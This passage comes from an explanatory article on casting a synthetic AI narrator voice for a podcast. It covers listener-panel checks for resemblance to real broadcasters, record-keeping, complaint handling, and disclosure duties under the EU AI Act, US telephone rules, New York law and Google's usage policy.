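A panel of 20 listeners can miss a resemblance that matters. If a voice would remind 5% of the audience of the same broadcaster, a panel of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of those people, and a panel of 60 has about a 95% chance. One listener mentioning an uncle is not a concern, but if three people independently name the same broadcaster, the producer should choose another candidate. The panel needs to include people from the podcast's main market because they know the broadcasters there.

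Keeping a dated file with the exact description, the voice ID, the original sample and the listeners' answers also helps. OpenAI's casting records were its best evidence in the Sky dispute. The file should be stored outside Google's servers, because a complaint could arrive after Google has deleted an unused voice. Such a file can show that nobody set out to imitate a particular person, but not that the voice doesn't resemble them, so it would have been of limited use in the Berlin case.

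If a serious complaint arrives, the producer can stop using the voice while comparing it with recordings of the person. Replacing the engineer's voice in one episode would cost less than a dollar, plus the time to direct and check the new version, so it would be much cheaper than arguing about whether the resemblance is legally significant.

### When to disclose that a voice is synthetic

The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed extra time to mark the output of systems already on the market, but Google released Gemini 3.8 in September, after the cut-off. The Act can also apply to businesses outside the EU when people inside it hear the output, so it may apply to the Glasgow producer if the podcast has listeners in Dublin.

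These are some of the main rules that could affect a designed voice:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | The provider of the AI system, such as Google | Synthetic audio needs a machine-readable mark |
| EU AI Act, conversations | The provider of a voice agent | People must know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| EU AI Act, deepfakes | A business or other professional user | Audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely seem authentic needs a disclosure |
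| US telephone rules | The caller | Many calls with AI voices need the recipient's prior consent |
| New York's synthetic performer law | The advertiser | Advertisements with synthetic performers need a disclosure, but audio-only ones are exempt |

SynthID may help Google meet the marking duty, but it doesn't let listeners know that the voice is synthetic. The deepfake rule matters most for the podcast. The engineer is an invented character, so his voice isn't automatically a deepfake, but it could be one if he sounds like a real broadcaster and listeners would believe that the broadcaster was speaking. The definition doesn't require an intention to imitate, so an accidental resemblance might be enough. The disclosure can be less prominent in an evidently fictional or artistic work, but it is still required.

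Even where no law requires a notice, Google forbids users from deceptively claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content. Crediting the narration to "Hamish Reid, retired engineer" could therefore break this rule. The notice "The narrator is a fictional character with an AI-generated voice" is accurate and takes about four seconds to say. Claiming "This voice isn't based on any real person" is riskier, because the producer doesn't know whose recordings trained the model.
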